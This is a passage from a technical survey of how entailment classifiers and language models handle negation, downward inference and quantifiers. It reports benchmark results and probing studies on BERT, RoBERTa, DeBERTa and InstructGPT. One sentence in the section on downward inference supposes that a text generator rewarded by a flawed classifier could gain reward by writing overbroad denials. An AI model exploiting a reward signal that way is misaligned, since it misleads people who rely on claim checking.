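BERT did worse, with 57.6% on the new RTE pairs, 44.4% on SNLI and 63.9% on MultiNLI. On RTE and SNLI, all three models scored below the baseline. These comparisons exaggerate the models' failure, because the training corpora had roughly equal numbers of each label, while most of the new SNLI pairs were neutral. The MultiNLI pairs have the most even labels, so they allow the fairest comparison. RoBERTa beat the baseline there by 27 points but scored 21 points lower than on the original pairs.

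A low score does not show whether a model ignored the negation or overreacted to it, but the RTE pairs with a negated hypothesis allow an estimate. Of these pairs, 91% are not entailments, and RoBERTa got 48.6% of all the pairs wrong. Even if it rejected every true entailment, that would explain errors on only 9.0% of the pairs, so on at least 39.6% it accepted a negated hypothesis that the premise does not support. That is at least 44% of the non-entailments. The same calculation for BERT gives at least 57%. Some of these errors have nothing to do with negation, since RoBERTa also mislabelled 24% of the original RTE pairs.

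Many of the new pairs do not test important negations either. In samples of 100, the negation was unimportant in 56% of the RTE pairs, 42% of the SNLI pairs and 43% of the MultiNLI pairs.

A larger version of RoBERTa removed the accuracy gap between the original and new pairs on RTE, but not on SNLI or MultiNLI. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, compared the base version with one almost three times its size. Accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.7% to 84.7% for RTE, but only from 55.2% to 56.0% for SNLI. For MultiNLI, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on both the new pairs (from 67.1% to 69.9%) and the original pairs, so the gap remained at 20.7 points.

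Hossain and colleagues also added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 88.2% on RTE and from 52.0% to 75.3% on SNLI, but only from 64.0% to 67.3% on MultiNLI. Part of the gain on RTE may come from learning that "not entailment" is now the usual answer, since always giving that answer would be right about 79% of the time.

Such networks may still be able to learn negation, despite the small gain on MultiNLI. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that the larger RoBERTa scored between 97.5% and 100% on the six parts of ScoNe-NLI, a set of negated pairs derived from SNLI, after training on other pairs from that set. The training and test sentences in ScoNe-NLI are much alike, whereas MultiNLI has longer sentences from many genres.

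### Negation inside a phrase

Adding "not" to the main verb usually negates the whole clause. But in "They saw not one but three dolphins", "not" applies only to "one", and the sentence still means that they saw dolphins. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced NaN-NLI, a test suite of 258 premise-hypothesis pairs for negation with this narrower scope. The 48 premises come from a 2002 chapter on negation by the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Rodney Huddleston. Each is paired with about five hypotheses, written by changing as few words as possible.

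RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.86 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a negation, 0.68 on the negated MultiNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues, and 0.58 on NaN-NLI, where it labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. After further training on the negated MultiNLI pairs, its NaN-NLI score rose to 0.63 and the number of premises with every hypothesis correct rose to 14.

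This second version made the most errors where "not" combines with a quantifier, as in "not all", "not many" or "not one". It got 56% of those pairs wrong, compared with 42% for "not" before a negative adjective ("not unattractive") and 26% for "not even" and "not only". It made no errors on contrasts such as "not on Friday but on Saturday". The individual rates are imprecise because the 258 pairs are spread over nine constructions, but the same weakness appears in a larger group of 133 pairs that involve both negation and quantity, where the F1 score was 0.49.

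Some of these errors come from missing a quantity's upper limit. The model correctly inferred from "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" that more than two did, but it also incorrectly inferred that more than three did. Another apparent error may be a labeling mistake. The suite labels "Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten" as contradicting the claim that the company was in the top ten one year ago. The premise places the ranking within the last two years, which allows for one year ago, so the model's answer of "neutral" is defensible.

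The version trained only on MultiNLI erred mostly by wrongly labelling pairs as entailment. The version with further training also chose entailment more often when the hypothesis contained no negation. The correct labels do not explain this preference, because hypotheses without a negation make up 31% of the entailments and 34% of the contradictions. It probably arises because the premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words, which in MultiNLI usually indicates entailment.

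### Removing one negation at a time

A classifier can label a negated pair correctly without accounting for the negation. It may rely on the other words, or respond to the negation word regardless of what that word applies to. Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) tested for both possibilities in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* by removing a negation from a pair and comparing the classifier's answers before and after.

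In one example, the premise is "My grandfather was not a nice man" and the hypothesis is that he was the nicest guy you'll ever meet. The label is contradiction. Without "not", it becomes neutral, because a nice man need not be the nicest. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" both times has ignored the negation. In another example, rabbis "were not impressed by these signs", which entails that they saw the signs. Removing "not" doesn't change the label, because they must also have seen the signs to be impressed by them. A classifier that changes its prediction here is wrongly sensitive to the negation.

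The researchers made such pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese from XNLI, a set of MultiNLI-style pairs with human translations. They corrected the grammar by hand and relabelled every altered pair. In English, 69% of the negations were important. The classifier was a multilingual version of BERT trained only on English MultiNLI. The results include only pairs whose original version it labelled correctly.

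When removing the only negation turned a contradiction into an entailment, the classifier gave the right new label for 72% of the English pairs and 41% of the Chinese ones. It still predicted "contradiction" for 10% of the English pairs and 31% of the Chinese ones. Removing an unimportant negation from English pairs should not have changed the label, but the classifier's prediction changed for 15% of entailments, 20% of neutral pairs and 15% of contradictions.

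Hartmann and colleagues also compared the negated MultiNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues with the original pairs. When "not" turned an entailment into a contradiction, the classifier got 85% right and kept "entailment" for 13%. When "not" turned a contradiction into an entailment, the classifier got only 34% right and kept "contradiction" for 36%.

If the classifier still answers "contradiction" after someone adds "not", it could be ignoring the word or treating it as a sign of contradiction. A bias toward "contradiction" cannot explain an answer that stays "entailment", so the 13% is the clearer measure of ignored negations. The 85% may overstate how well the classifier understands negation, since the bias alone would produce the right answer in those cases.

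### How one classifier makes both errors

The right way to handle a negation depends on whether the two texts describe the same event and whether they agree about it. For simple sentences, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, express this as a product, which in slightly simpler notation is

r = m × p × h

Here m is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise, while p and h are +1 for an affirmative premise or hypothesis and −1 for a negated one. A result of 1 means entailment, −1 means contradiction and 0 means neutral. The formula gives the correct labels for all four pairs about the vacant lot. It does not cover the pair about computers, where one sentence contains more information than the other. Even on MultiNLI sets that fit the formula, the prompted language model Qwen3-8B labelled 80% of individual pairs correctly but got all four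 pairs right in only 55% of the sets.

A classifier can imitate this calculation without analyzing scope by treating shared words as a sign that both texts describe the same event, then checking which texts contain a negation word. Training on MultiNLI encourages this. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label. In 133 of those 261, only the premise has a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A classifier could therefore label up to 95% of these pairs correctly by answering "contradiction" if only the premise has a negation and "entailment" otherwise.

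An earlier experiment suggests that classifiers learn to associate negation words with non-entailment. McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tested five models on 88 pairs such as the premise "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and the hypothesis "They heard the tapes". The hypothesis does not follow, with or without "no". The models classified only 3% to 24% of the pairs correctly, mostly those with a negation in the premise. After the researchers deleted the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

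*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) describes both tendencies in InferSent, an older model. High word overlap made it avoid the label "contradiction", while a negation in only one of the texts led it to choose that label. The results on the multilingual pairs are consistent with this. In about 29% of the altered pairs, both texts had contained a negation, and removing one left a negation in only the other text. When Hartmann and colleagues excluded these pairs, the classifier did worse at recognizing contradictions.

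The RoBERTa version with further training on negated pairs makes both errors across two hypotheses from NaN-NLI. Both hypotheses have the premise "I found his story not wholly convincing".

- **"I found his story wholly not convincing."** This uses the same seven words, but now the story fails to convince at all. The suite labels the pair a contradiction. The overlap is complete and each sentence has one "not", so the shortcut gives entailment. The model answered "entailment".
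- **"I did not find his story wholly not convincing."** The two negations together mean that the story was at least partly convincing, and the suite labels the pair an entailment. Most words still overlap, but the hypothesis has a "not" on its main verb that the premise lacks, so comparing the negations suggests contradiction. The model answered "contradiction".

Under a stricter reading, both pairs are neutral, because a story that is "not wholly convincing" might not be convincing at all. The model's answers are wrong on either reading. In the first pair it missed the effect of moving "not", and in the second it treated an extra "not" as a denial. Making the model less sensitive to negation words in general might fix the second error but would not fix the first.

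The shortcut fits these two answers, but Truong and colleagues did not test whether the model used it, and it does not explain every error. The same model predicted that "Not even then did he lose patience" entails "Only then did he lose patience". Only the premise has a negation, so the shortcut would have given the correct label, contradiction. The exception for a negated premise may work mainly when "not" is attached to a verb, as in "I don't care". When "not" belongs to a phrase such as "not even then", word overlap may still determine the answer.

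## Inference in the wrong direction under "not", "no" and "every"

The most regular error entailment classifiers make is treating downward contexts as upward. They accept the step from "not holding flowers" to "not holding plants" and reject the valid step in the other direction. Guessing would get about half of such pairs right, but BERT trained on SNLI got only 2% right. In claim checking, a classifier with this error accepts denials that are broader than the evidence supports, and a generator rewarded by the classifier could get more reward by writing them.

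### One noun replaced under "not"

The pair about plants and flowers comes from Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a test set that Geiger and colleagues built from SNLI's training sentences to isolate this error. They found replacement nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept a noun only if it also occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence sounded natural. They paired the original and new sentences in both orders, so each replacement gave one entailment pair and one neutral pair. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,476 have no negation and 1,202 have the noun within the scope of "not".

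The words in these pairs all occur in the training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a failure on them. Both sentences of a negated pair contain the same "not", so a classifier cannot infer the label by checking which sentence has a negation word.

The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after further training on some of the negated pairs. CBOW adds up the word vectors regardless of word order, BiLSTM processes each sentence word by word, and ESIM also matches words across the two sentences.

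| Model | SNLI | MoNLI, no negation | MoNLI, "not" | SNLI after further training | MoNLI, "not", after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before the further training, BERT was the most accurate of the four models on pairs without negation and the least accurate on negated pairs. It labelled only about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs correctly, so reversing its answers would have made nearly all of them right. BERT evidently identified the relation between the two nouns correctly but gave the answer that would be correct without "not". Its accuracy on the whole set was about 53%, which on its own would look like guessing.

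Only 38 of SNLI's training examples have a negation in both sentences, so the models had almost no chance to learn that negation reverses the direction of inference. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data barely changed Geiger and colleagues' results. Most of those examples probably don't depend on the direction of inference. Yanaka and colleagues found 1,700 MultiNLI training pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences, but only 77 downward inferences in the entire training set. One of the 77 has the premise "No racin' on the Range" and the hypothesis that no horse racing is allowed there.

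### What the further training taught

Before training the models further, Geiger and colleagues split the negated pairs so that no replaced noun appeared in both the training and test sets. A model that had only memorized which answer goes with "instrument" under "not" would do no better on "dog". All four models passed this test, but only BERT did so without losing much accuracy on SNLI. ESIM lost 31 points.

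This test was easier than it sounds because every training and test pair contained "not". A model could succeed by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for a negation. Even CBOW, which cannot work out scope because it ignores word order, scored 95.5%. The test set was also narrow, with 152 of its 200 pairs built around "dog" or "building" and the rest around four other nouns.

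Further runs showed that the models had learned how the nouns were related, such as that a dog is an animal, from general text. BERT scored 96.7% on the negated test pairs without any training on SNLI, and ESIM scored 98.0%. Without word representations learned from general text, BERT scored 62.3% and ESIM scored 35.5%. About a thousand examples were enough to teach the models to reverse the relation in negated sentences.

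### Whether BERT carries out the rule

A short procedure solves MoNLI perfectly. Geiger and colleagues call it INFER:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns and store it in a variable, *lexrel*. The premise's noun is either more specific than the hypothesis's noun or more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the stored relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

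A network could give the same answers by other means, so the researchers looked inside the BERT model that had received the further training. They examined the 36 vectors that its 12 layers produce for the opening marker and the two nouns. They first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's vectors. To check that the probes were not just memorizing examples, they also trained them on random labels, where a good probe should do badly. The probes could predict *lexrel* from every vector except those for the opening marker in the first two layers, and the final answer from every vector except those for the same marker in the first four.

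A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To test for use, the researchers ran BERT on one pair i, replaced one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from another pair j, and recorded the new answer. If the vector holds *lexrel*, INFER predicts the result:

- If *lexrel* is the same for i and j, the answer stays the same.
- If *lexrel* differs, the answer reverses.

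For example, if both sentences contain "not", a premise with "trees" entails a hypothesis with "elms". Inserting the vector from a pair with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis should change the answer to "neutral", because the relation now runs from specific to general, which is not an entailment under "not".

The researchers made about seven million such swaps at the most promising vector, the third layer's vector for the hypothesis's noun. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, in which every swap within the group had the predicted effect. Random effects would almost never produce a group of more than 20. The four groups together cover at most 9% of MoNLI, though, and the largest involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. BERT follows the procedure for some families of nouns. It may do so for others, since the researchers ran the full set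 of swaps on only one vector and did not search exhaustively for groups.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) later found a much closer match in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a method that allowed for the possibility that BERT could spread a variable over many neurons. They learned a rotation of the vector's coordinates and then swapped only some of the rotated ones. In the ninth layer's vector for the opening marker, 256 coordinates behaved like the relation between the nouns and another 256 like the presence of "not", and every swap had the predicted effect.

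However, the researchers could split the relation's coordinates into one set for each noun, and swapping one noun's set still had the predicted effect 98% of the time. BERT therefore seems to represent the two nouns separately at that layer, instead of the relation between them. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the examples they had used to learn the rotation. In a control experiment on a different task, the method also partly succeeded on a network with random weights when the network was very large for its input.

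### "Every", "no", "without" and "if"

MoNLI tests only "not". Yanaka and colleagues covered many more downward words in the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). They started from grammatically analysed sentences and had a program mark each phrase as upward or downward. Crowdworkers, who didn't need to know any logic, then replaced an underlined phrase with something more specific. The label was therefore entailment if the program had marked the phrase downward and non-entailment if upward.

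This produced 15,339 pairs, and three workers judged each one. All three confirmed the calculated label for 3,354 pairs, or 22%, and the researchers kept only those. Workers could also reject a pair as unnatural, so the low figure is partly due to odd sentences. Swapping premise and hypothesis where possible raised the number to 4,068. Another 1,314 pairs came from linguistics publications and older test sets. In total, MED has 1,820 upward pairs, 3,270 downward pairs and 292 that are neither. Its only labels are entailment and non-entailment.

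Rozanova and colleagues later ran the larger version of RoBERTa on the same pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent. KIM is an older design that uses a database of word relations, and HELP is an additional training set.

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | none | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 |
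| RoBERTa, large | MultiNLI | 82.1 | 25.8 |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 |
| RoBERTa, large | MultiNLI and HELP | 64.5 | 86.3 |

Among models trained without the HELP dataset, those that did better on upward pairs did worse on downward ones. KIM's database of word relations did not help on downward pairs, because knowing that a poodle is a dog leads to the wrong answer there if the classifier ignores the context.

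Results on MED also suggest that BERT was not simply treating every context as upward. Most of the downward pairs don't depend on the relation between two words. In many, the hypothesis adds detail, as when "I never had a girlfriend before" entails that the speaker never had a taller girlfriend. BERT could fail such a pair because it treats "never" as upward, or because it applies a cruder rule that a longer sentence entails a shorter one.

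Pairs with "or" separate the two explanations, because adding "or" makes a phrase longer but more general. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", and a model that treated every context as upward would get this right. BERT got only 4.2% of the 96 upward pairs with "or" right, but 80.4% of the 138 downward ones, where the longer sentence entails the shorter. It therefore seems to have followed the cruder rule when phrases were added or removed. That rule cannot explain its score of 2.2% on MoNLI, where both sentences have the same number of words. BERT probably relied on both rules, which give the same answer whenever the extra words are an ordinary modifier.

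### Training on one direction at the expense of the other

HELP is an automatically generated set of about 36,000 pairs, of which 21,192 are downward and 7,784 upward. Adding it to MultiNLI raised BERT's downward accuracy on MED by 47.5 points and lowered its upward accuracy by 6.7. To examine this trade-off, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on up to 5,000 HELP pairs from a single direction. Training on more upward pairs improved accuracy on upward inferences and reduced it on downward ones, while downward pairs had the opposite effect. When they mixed the two kinds, downward accuracy overtook upward accuracy once more than half of the training pairs were downward.

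A model that had learned how contexts work would not have to give up one direction to gain the other. The results for particular constructions suggest that BERT learned something less general:

- **Two reversals.** Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on the 240 pairs in which two downward words cancel out. BERT had been right on most of them because it ignored both words.
- **Conditionals.** Accuracy on downward pairs with "if" or a similar word rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%.
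- **"Or".** Accuracy on downward pairs with "or" fell from 80.4% to 40.6%, as if BERT had replaced one rule about sentence length with its opposite.

The word "few" appeared in 148 of the 394 problems that every model got wrong. When the researchers replaced it with "a few", which is upward monotone, or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers as before. Logicians disagree about the monotonicity of "few" with respect to the noun after it, but the researchers' example concerns the verb phrase, where "few" is clearly downward monotone.

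HELP had a larger effect on RoBERTa. Its accuracy on negated MoNLI pairs rose from 5.3% to 98.7%, with almost no loss on the others, but on MED it lost nearly 18 points on upward pairs. The training therefore corrected inference under "not" but made the model reverse too often elsewhere. Accuracy also dropped from 94.1% to 82.7% on MultiNLI and from 93.1% to 74.4% on SNLI. Some of that loss may occur because HELP contains no contradictions, so a model trained on it may stop predicting that label.

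Rozanova and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by first training RoBERTa to classify contexts, such as "Every x laughed", as upward or downward. Models learned this task well, with F1 scores of about 0.97 on new contexts, but learning it did not make them much better at using that information for inference. The extra step cut the loss on SNLI from 19 points to 11, while the loss on MultiNLI grew slightly and the score on MED fell by one point.

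### Whether the vectors show the direction

In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether classifiers represent the direction of a context. They combined contexts and noun pairs into thousands of new examples. For instance, "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" can be combined with "fruit" and "raspberries". They then trained linear probes on the classifiers' vectors for the two inserted phrases. One probe predicted whether the context was upward or downward, which guessing would get right about half the time. Another predicted the relation between the phrases, where always choosing the most common answer would score about 40%. No context or noun pair appeared in both the training and test sets. The table shows accuracy in percent for the probes and for the classifiers on MED.

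| Model | Further training | Probe for context | Probe for relation | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | none | 59 | 84 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, large | HELP | 84 | 76 | 78.2 |
| BART, large | none | 70 | 64 | 46.5 |
| BART, large | HELP | 73 | 70 | 77.2 |

RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI fits the pattern from MoNLI well. Its vectors encode how the two phrases are related but little about whether the context is upward or downward monotone. After training on HELP, the context's direction became much easier to read from the vectors, and the model's MED score rose by 32 points.

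The researchers concluded that a clear representation of the context is crucial for this kind of inference. BART, another network, fits that conclusion less well. Its MED score rose by almost as much as RoBERTa's, but the accuracy of its context probe, already fairly high, rose by only three points. BART may have learned to use information it already had, or it may hold the information in vectors that the probes did not examine. Either way, a probe's accuracy poorly predicts whether a classifier will infer in the right direction.

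### Zero, one and two negations

A classifier that has learned to reverse the direction of inference under "not" must still determine whether a particular "not" applies to the noun and whether a second negation cancels it. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs into a set of six. In one set, about a cowboy falling off a horse, the noun changes from "horse" to "racehorse". In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation does not apply to the fall. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", both negations apply to the fall and cancel out.

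The researchers tested DeBERTa, a later design than RoBERTa, after training on MultiNLI and two other NLI sets, and again after further training. The table shows accuracy in percent, with results for the negated pairs from Hossain and colleagues in the last column.

| Negations | Standard NLI data | With MoNLI | With MED | With Hossain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.0 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
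| one, not over the noun | 86.0 | 87.5 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| two, neither over the noun | 81.5 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| one, over the noun | 5.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 37.0 |
| two, one of them over the noun | 5.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 29.0 |
| two, both over the noun | 91.0 | 8.9 | 58.9 | 70.4 |

When trained on standard data, DeBERTa scored over 80% where ignoring the negations gives the right answer and 5% where it doesn't. Training on MoNLI fixed the failures in both low-scoring rows but sharply lowered accuracy in the last row.

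The MoNLI-trained model's results fit a rule that considers only the nearest "not", such as the one in "did not fall off", and reverses the inference once. MoNLI has no examples with two negations over the same noun, so nothing in it contradicts that rule. The model did not simply reverse whenever "not" appeared, since it was usually right when the negation applied to something else and when there was no negation. It did not count negations either, because it would then have failed on a single negation that did not apply to the noun and succeeded when two cancelled out. After training on ScoNe as well, DeBERTa scored 100% in every row, close to the larger RoBERTa's result on the same set.

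The same weakness appeared in InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022 that received the task as a written instruction. With worked examples and a request to reason step by step, it scored 82% overall, only 16 points above the 66% scored by a baseline that ignores every negation. It got at least 97% where no negation applied to the noun and 89% where two did, but only 69% where one did. With a second, irrelevant negation in the sentence, it scored below 50%.

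The form of the task explains at least part of this. When She and colleagues asked the same model to continue short stories, such as one about a boy who does or doesn't like mathematics and has to take calculus, 92% of its continuations fitted the negation without examples in the prompt and 95% with them. But the stories are a looser test, because many continuations can be acceptable.

### Error rates for different quantifiers

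In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) sorted the hypotheses in SNLI, MultiNLI and the harder Adversarial NLI (ANLI) by the quantifiers they contain. About one in ten hypotheses has a quantifier, counting numbers as quantifiers. The researchers tested large versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on a mixture of these corpora and FEVER.

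They also built GQNLI, a challenge set of 300 pairs with 30 premises. They selected sentences that RoBERTa classified wrongly or with low confidence, then replaced other words to produce more examples. A version of DeBERTa did best of the eleven models they tested on it. The table shows error rates in percent and leaves out quantifiers with fewer than 30 examples in the ordinary corpora.

| Quantifier | Examples in ordinary corpora | BERT | RoBERTa | Best model on GQNLI |
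|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact number | 1,688 | 15 | 12 | 55 |
| all, every | 611 | 17 | 15 | 45 |
| some | 517 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| more than *k* | 85 | 27 | 32 | 51 |
| most | 78 | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| few | 46 | 26 | 22 | 44 |
| each other | 44 | 16 | 16 | 56 |
| any quantifier | 3,131 | 17 | 15 | 52 |
| all hypotheses | not applicable | 16 | 13 | not applicable |

In ordinary corpora, a quantifier raises the error rate by only one or two points on average. "More than *k*", "most" and "few" are harder, though their figures come from fewer than 100 examples each. "All" seems to cause no problems, but the table doesn't show whether the classifiers handle both of its directions correctly. Many hypotheses contain "all" without depending on it, and most of the errors in MED's downward pairs would never come up in these corpora.

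Error rates on GQNLI are high partly because the researchers chose sentences that had already fooled a similar model. Random guessing would be wrong 67% of the time. Still, models that were not used in the selection also did badly, and some of their errors had nothing to do with the quantifier. One version of DeBERTa correctly rejected a claim about the share of children in red tops when two thirds wore red and one third wore green. It got the same problem wrong after the researchers changed the colours to beige and cyan.

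Cui and colleagues found that the hardest examples combined quantifiers with negation, with other quantifiers, or with a group and its parts. In a typical problem, the premise is that five of six dogs are running, and the hypothesis is that one dog sits. The hypothesis doesn't follow, because the sixth dog could be standing.

Models do better on tests that remove everything except the logic. In *Not all quantifiers are equal*, Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues (2023) described small groups of people and their jobs, then asked models whether a sentence such as "All bee-keepers are scientists" was true of the group. They trained models on 8,000 examples for each of nine quantifiers. "Most" and "few" remained the hardest, as they are for people, but the models reached satisfactory accuracy on all nine. The downward "at most *k*" was no harder than the upward "at least *k*", with accuracies of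 96.6% and 94.2% in one set of results. A model can therefore learn what a downward quantifier means. However, these tests only required checking a sentence against a list of facts, which is a different skill from inferring one quantified sentence from another.

Researchers also disagree about how language models handle "few" before any training on inference. *Rarely a problem?* (2023) reports that 22 such models made poor predictions about the words that follow "few" and similar quantifiers, and that larger models did worse. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) attributes that result to an unsuitable test method. But using other measures on models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, Gupta found that larger models did worse with "most".

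### Training data or architecture

Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure under "not" to gaps in the training data. SNLI and MultiNLI contain almost no pairs that a model would get wrong by treating "not" as upward monotone, and training on about a thousand such pairs corrected the error in four quite different networks. Yanaka and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing from MED that if accuracy in each direction depends on which direction is more common in the training data, the networks may be unable to learn how a word such as "every" relates to the rest of the sentence.

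Chen (2021), in *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, built grammar into the network by combining the words of each sentence in the order given by its grammatical tree. Trained on HELP and a fifth of MultiNLI, the network scored 81.4% on MED's upward pairs and 74.5% on its downward pairs, better than BERT in both directions. Chen attributes this improvement to the tree. When the network was trained on HELP alone, replacing the tree with ordinary word order lowered its overall accuracy from 66.0% to 49.5%.

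The comparison with BERT does not isolate the effect of architecture, because BERT was trained on HELP and all of MultiNLI. The training mixture strongly affects accuracy. Adding part of MultiNLI to HELP raised the tree network's upward accuracy from 55.7% to 81.4%. RoBERTa and BART, which have no built-in grammar, scored slightly higher overall on MED after training on HELP, between 77% and 78% compared with the tree network's 75.7%. However, the tree network's accuracy is more even than RoBERTa's across the two directions.

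The training data explain the original failure well. The classifiers had no examples that taught them to reverse the direction of inference, and they learned to do so quickly once they were given some. The trade-off between directions is weaker evidence against the architecture than it first appears, because HELP has almost three times as many downward pairs as upward ones. What the networks learned from the new examples is harder to explain by the data alone. They either applied a rule for the nearest "not" that failed on two negations or reversed too often, even though the correct rule would have fitted the examples equally well. More varied examples can correct each of these mistakes, but someone has to anticipate them. Training both kinds of network on the same balanced data, and testing them on downward words absent from that data, would show how much the architecture contributes.

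### Newer models

Most published tests of inference direction used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer studies mainly measure related skills. In a pilot study for *LOGicalThought* (2025), newer language models scored 90% to 95% on existing NLI benchmarks when given a simple instruction. Such scores are weak evidence that a model infers in the right direction, since RoBERTa scored 94% on MultiNLI but got 95% of MoNLI's negated pairs wrong.

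*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also tested current models without separating upward from downward contexts. Models that can reason step by step are more likely to apply the rule than a classifier that produces three scores in one pass, but InstructGPT's results show that telling a model to reason is not always enough.

Recent evidence suggests that the form of a negation still affects models' performance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested language models on inferences about what is probable, using questions that expressed the same meaning either with a negative prefix or with "not". Accuracy differed greatly between the two forms. A test of whether current models infer in the right direction would therefore need to vary the wording of each downward context as well as the nouns inside it.

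## Negation in the language models underneath

An entailment classifier such as BERT is first pre-trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text, then trained to label pairs of premises and hypotheses. Classifiers learn to associate negation words with contradiction from the labelled pairs, but they may start ignoring "not" during pre-training. Before any entailment training, BERT often predicts the same missing word whether or not the sentence is negated. Text-generating models from 2026 make a similar mistake, although internal measurements show that they do respond to the negation.

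### "Birds can" and "Birds cannot"

A negated knowledge probe compares a language model's predictions for the missing word in a factual sentence, such as "Birds can ___", with its predictions for the negated sentence. Kassner and Schütze (2019) applied this method to LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that tests which facts a model has learned, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They negated 42,867 sentences and tested five models on them, including two sizes of BERT.

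The larger BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot". It also chose "dog" to complete both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___". Negation did sometimes change the answer. BERT's first choice for the owner of Lexus was Toyota, and its first choice for a company that does not own Lexus was Ferrari.

In the largest group of sentences, 20,006 facts from the database Wikidata, BERT's first choice stayed the same 45% of the time when the sentence was negated. For the larger version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%. With birth dates, BERT's first choice almost always changed, but many of the predictions made no sense.

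Kassner and Schütze also compared how the models ranked all the possible words for a sentence and its negation, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. BERT's correlation for the Wikidata group was 0.85. A reviewer suspected that any two rankings might look similar, so the researchers also compared affirmative sentences with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In most groups of facts, changing the subject changed the ranking more than adding "not" did.

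Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, found an even clearer pattern with 72 short sentences based on a 1983 psychology experiment. Sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" had two possible completions, here "bird" and "tree". Both sizes of BERT assigned a higher probability to the true completion in every affirmative sentence and to the false one in every negated sentence. In the original experiment, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after the last word also suggested that people expected "bird" in both cases. That response reflects how expected a word is, which BERT also learns to predict.

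### Likely words and true sentences

These probes measure which word is most likely to fill a blank, and that word does not always make the sentence true. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so even a perfect predictor of ordinary text might give "tree" a low probability. But "Birds cannot fly" does occur. Someone might say it about ostriches, offer it as a wrong answer in an exam or repeat it in disbelief. Kassner and Schütze add that the format does not let a model leave the blank empty when it has no good answer.

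A second set of sentences in Ettinger's study supports this objection. With negated sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the smaller BERT preferred the true completion 87.5% of the time and the larger one did so every time. With less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", neither model ever preferred the true completion. The set has only 16 items, so each percentage depends on a handful of sentences. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements were more frequent in BERT's training text. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which some models of this type responded to negation when given enough context.

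Kassner and Schütze removed the difference in frequency by training BERT from scratch on an artificial text with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. The text described 200 invented subjects with ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a subject was good, for example, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true. The training text included all the true sentences for 70% of the subjects. For the rest, it included only the affirmative or only the negated ones, and BERT had to predict the others.

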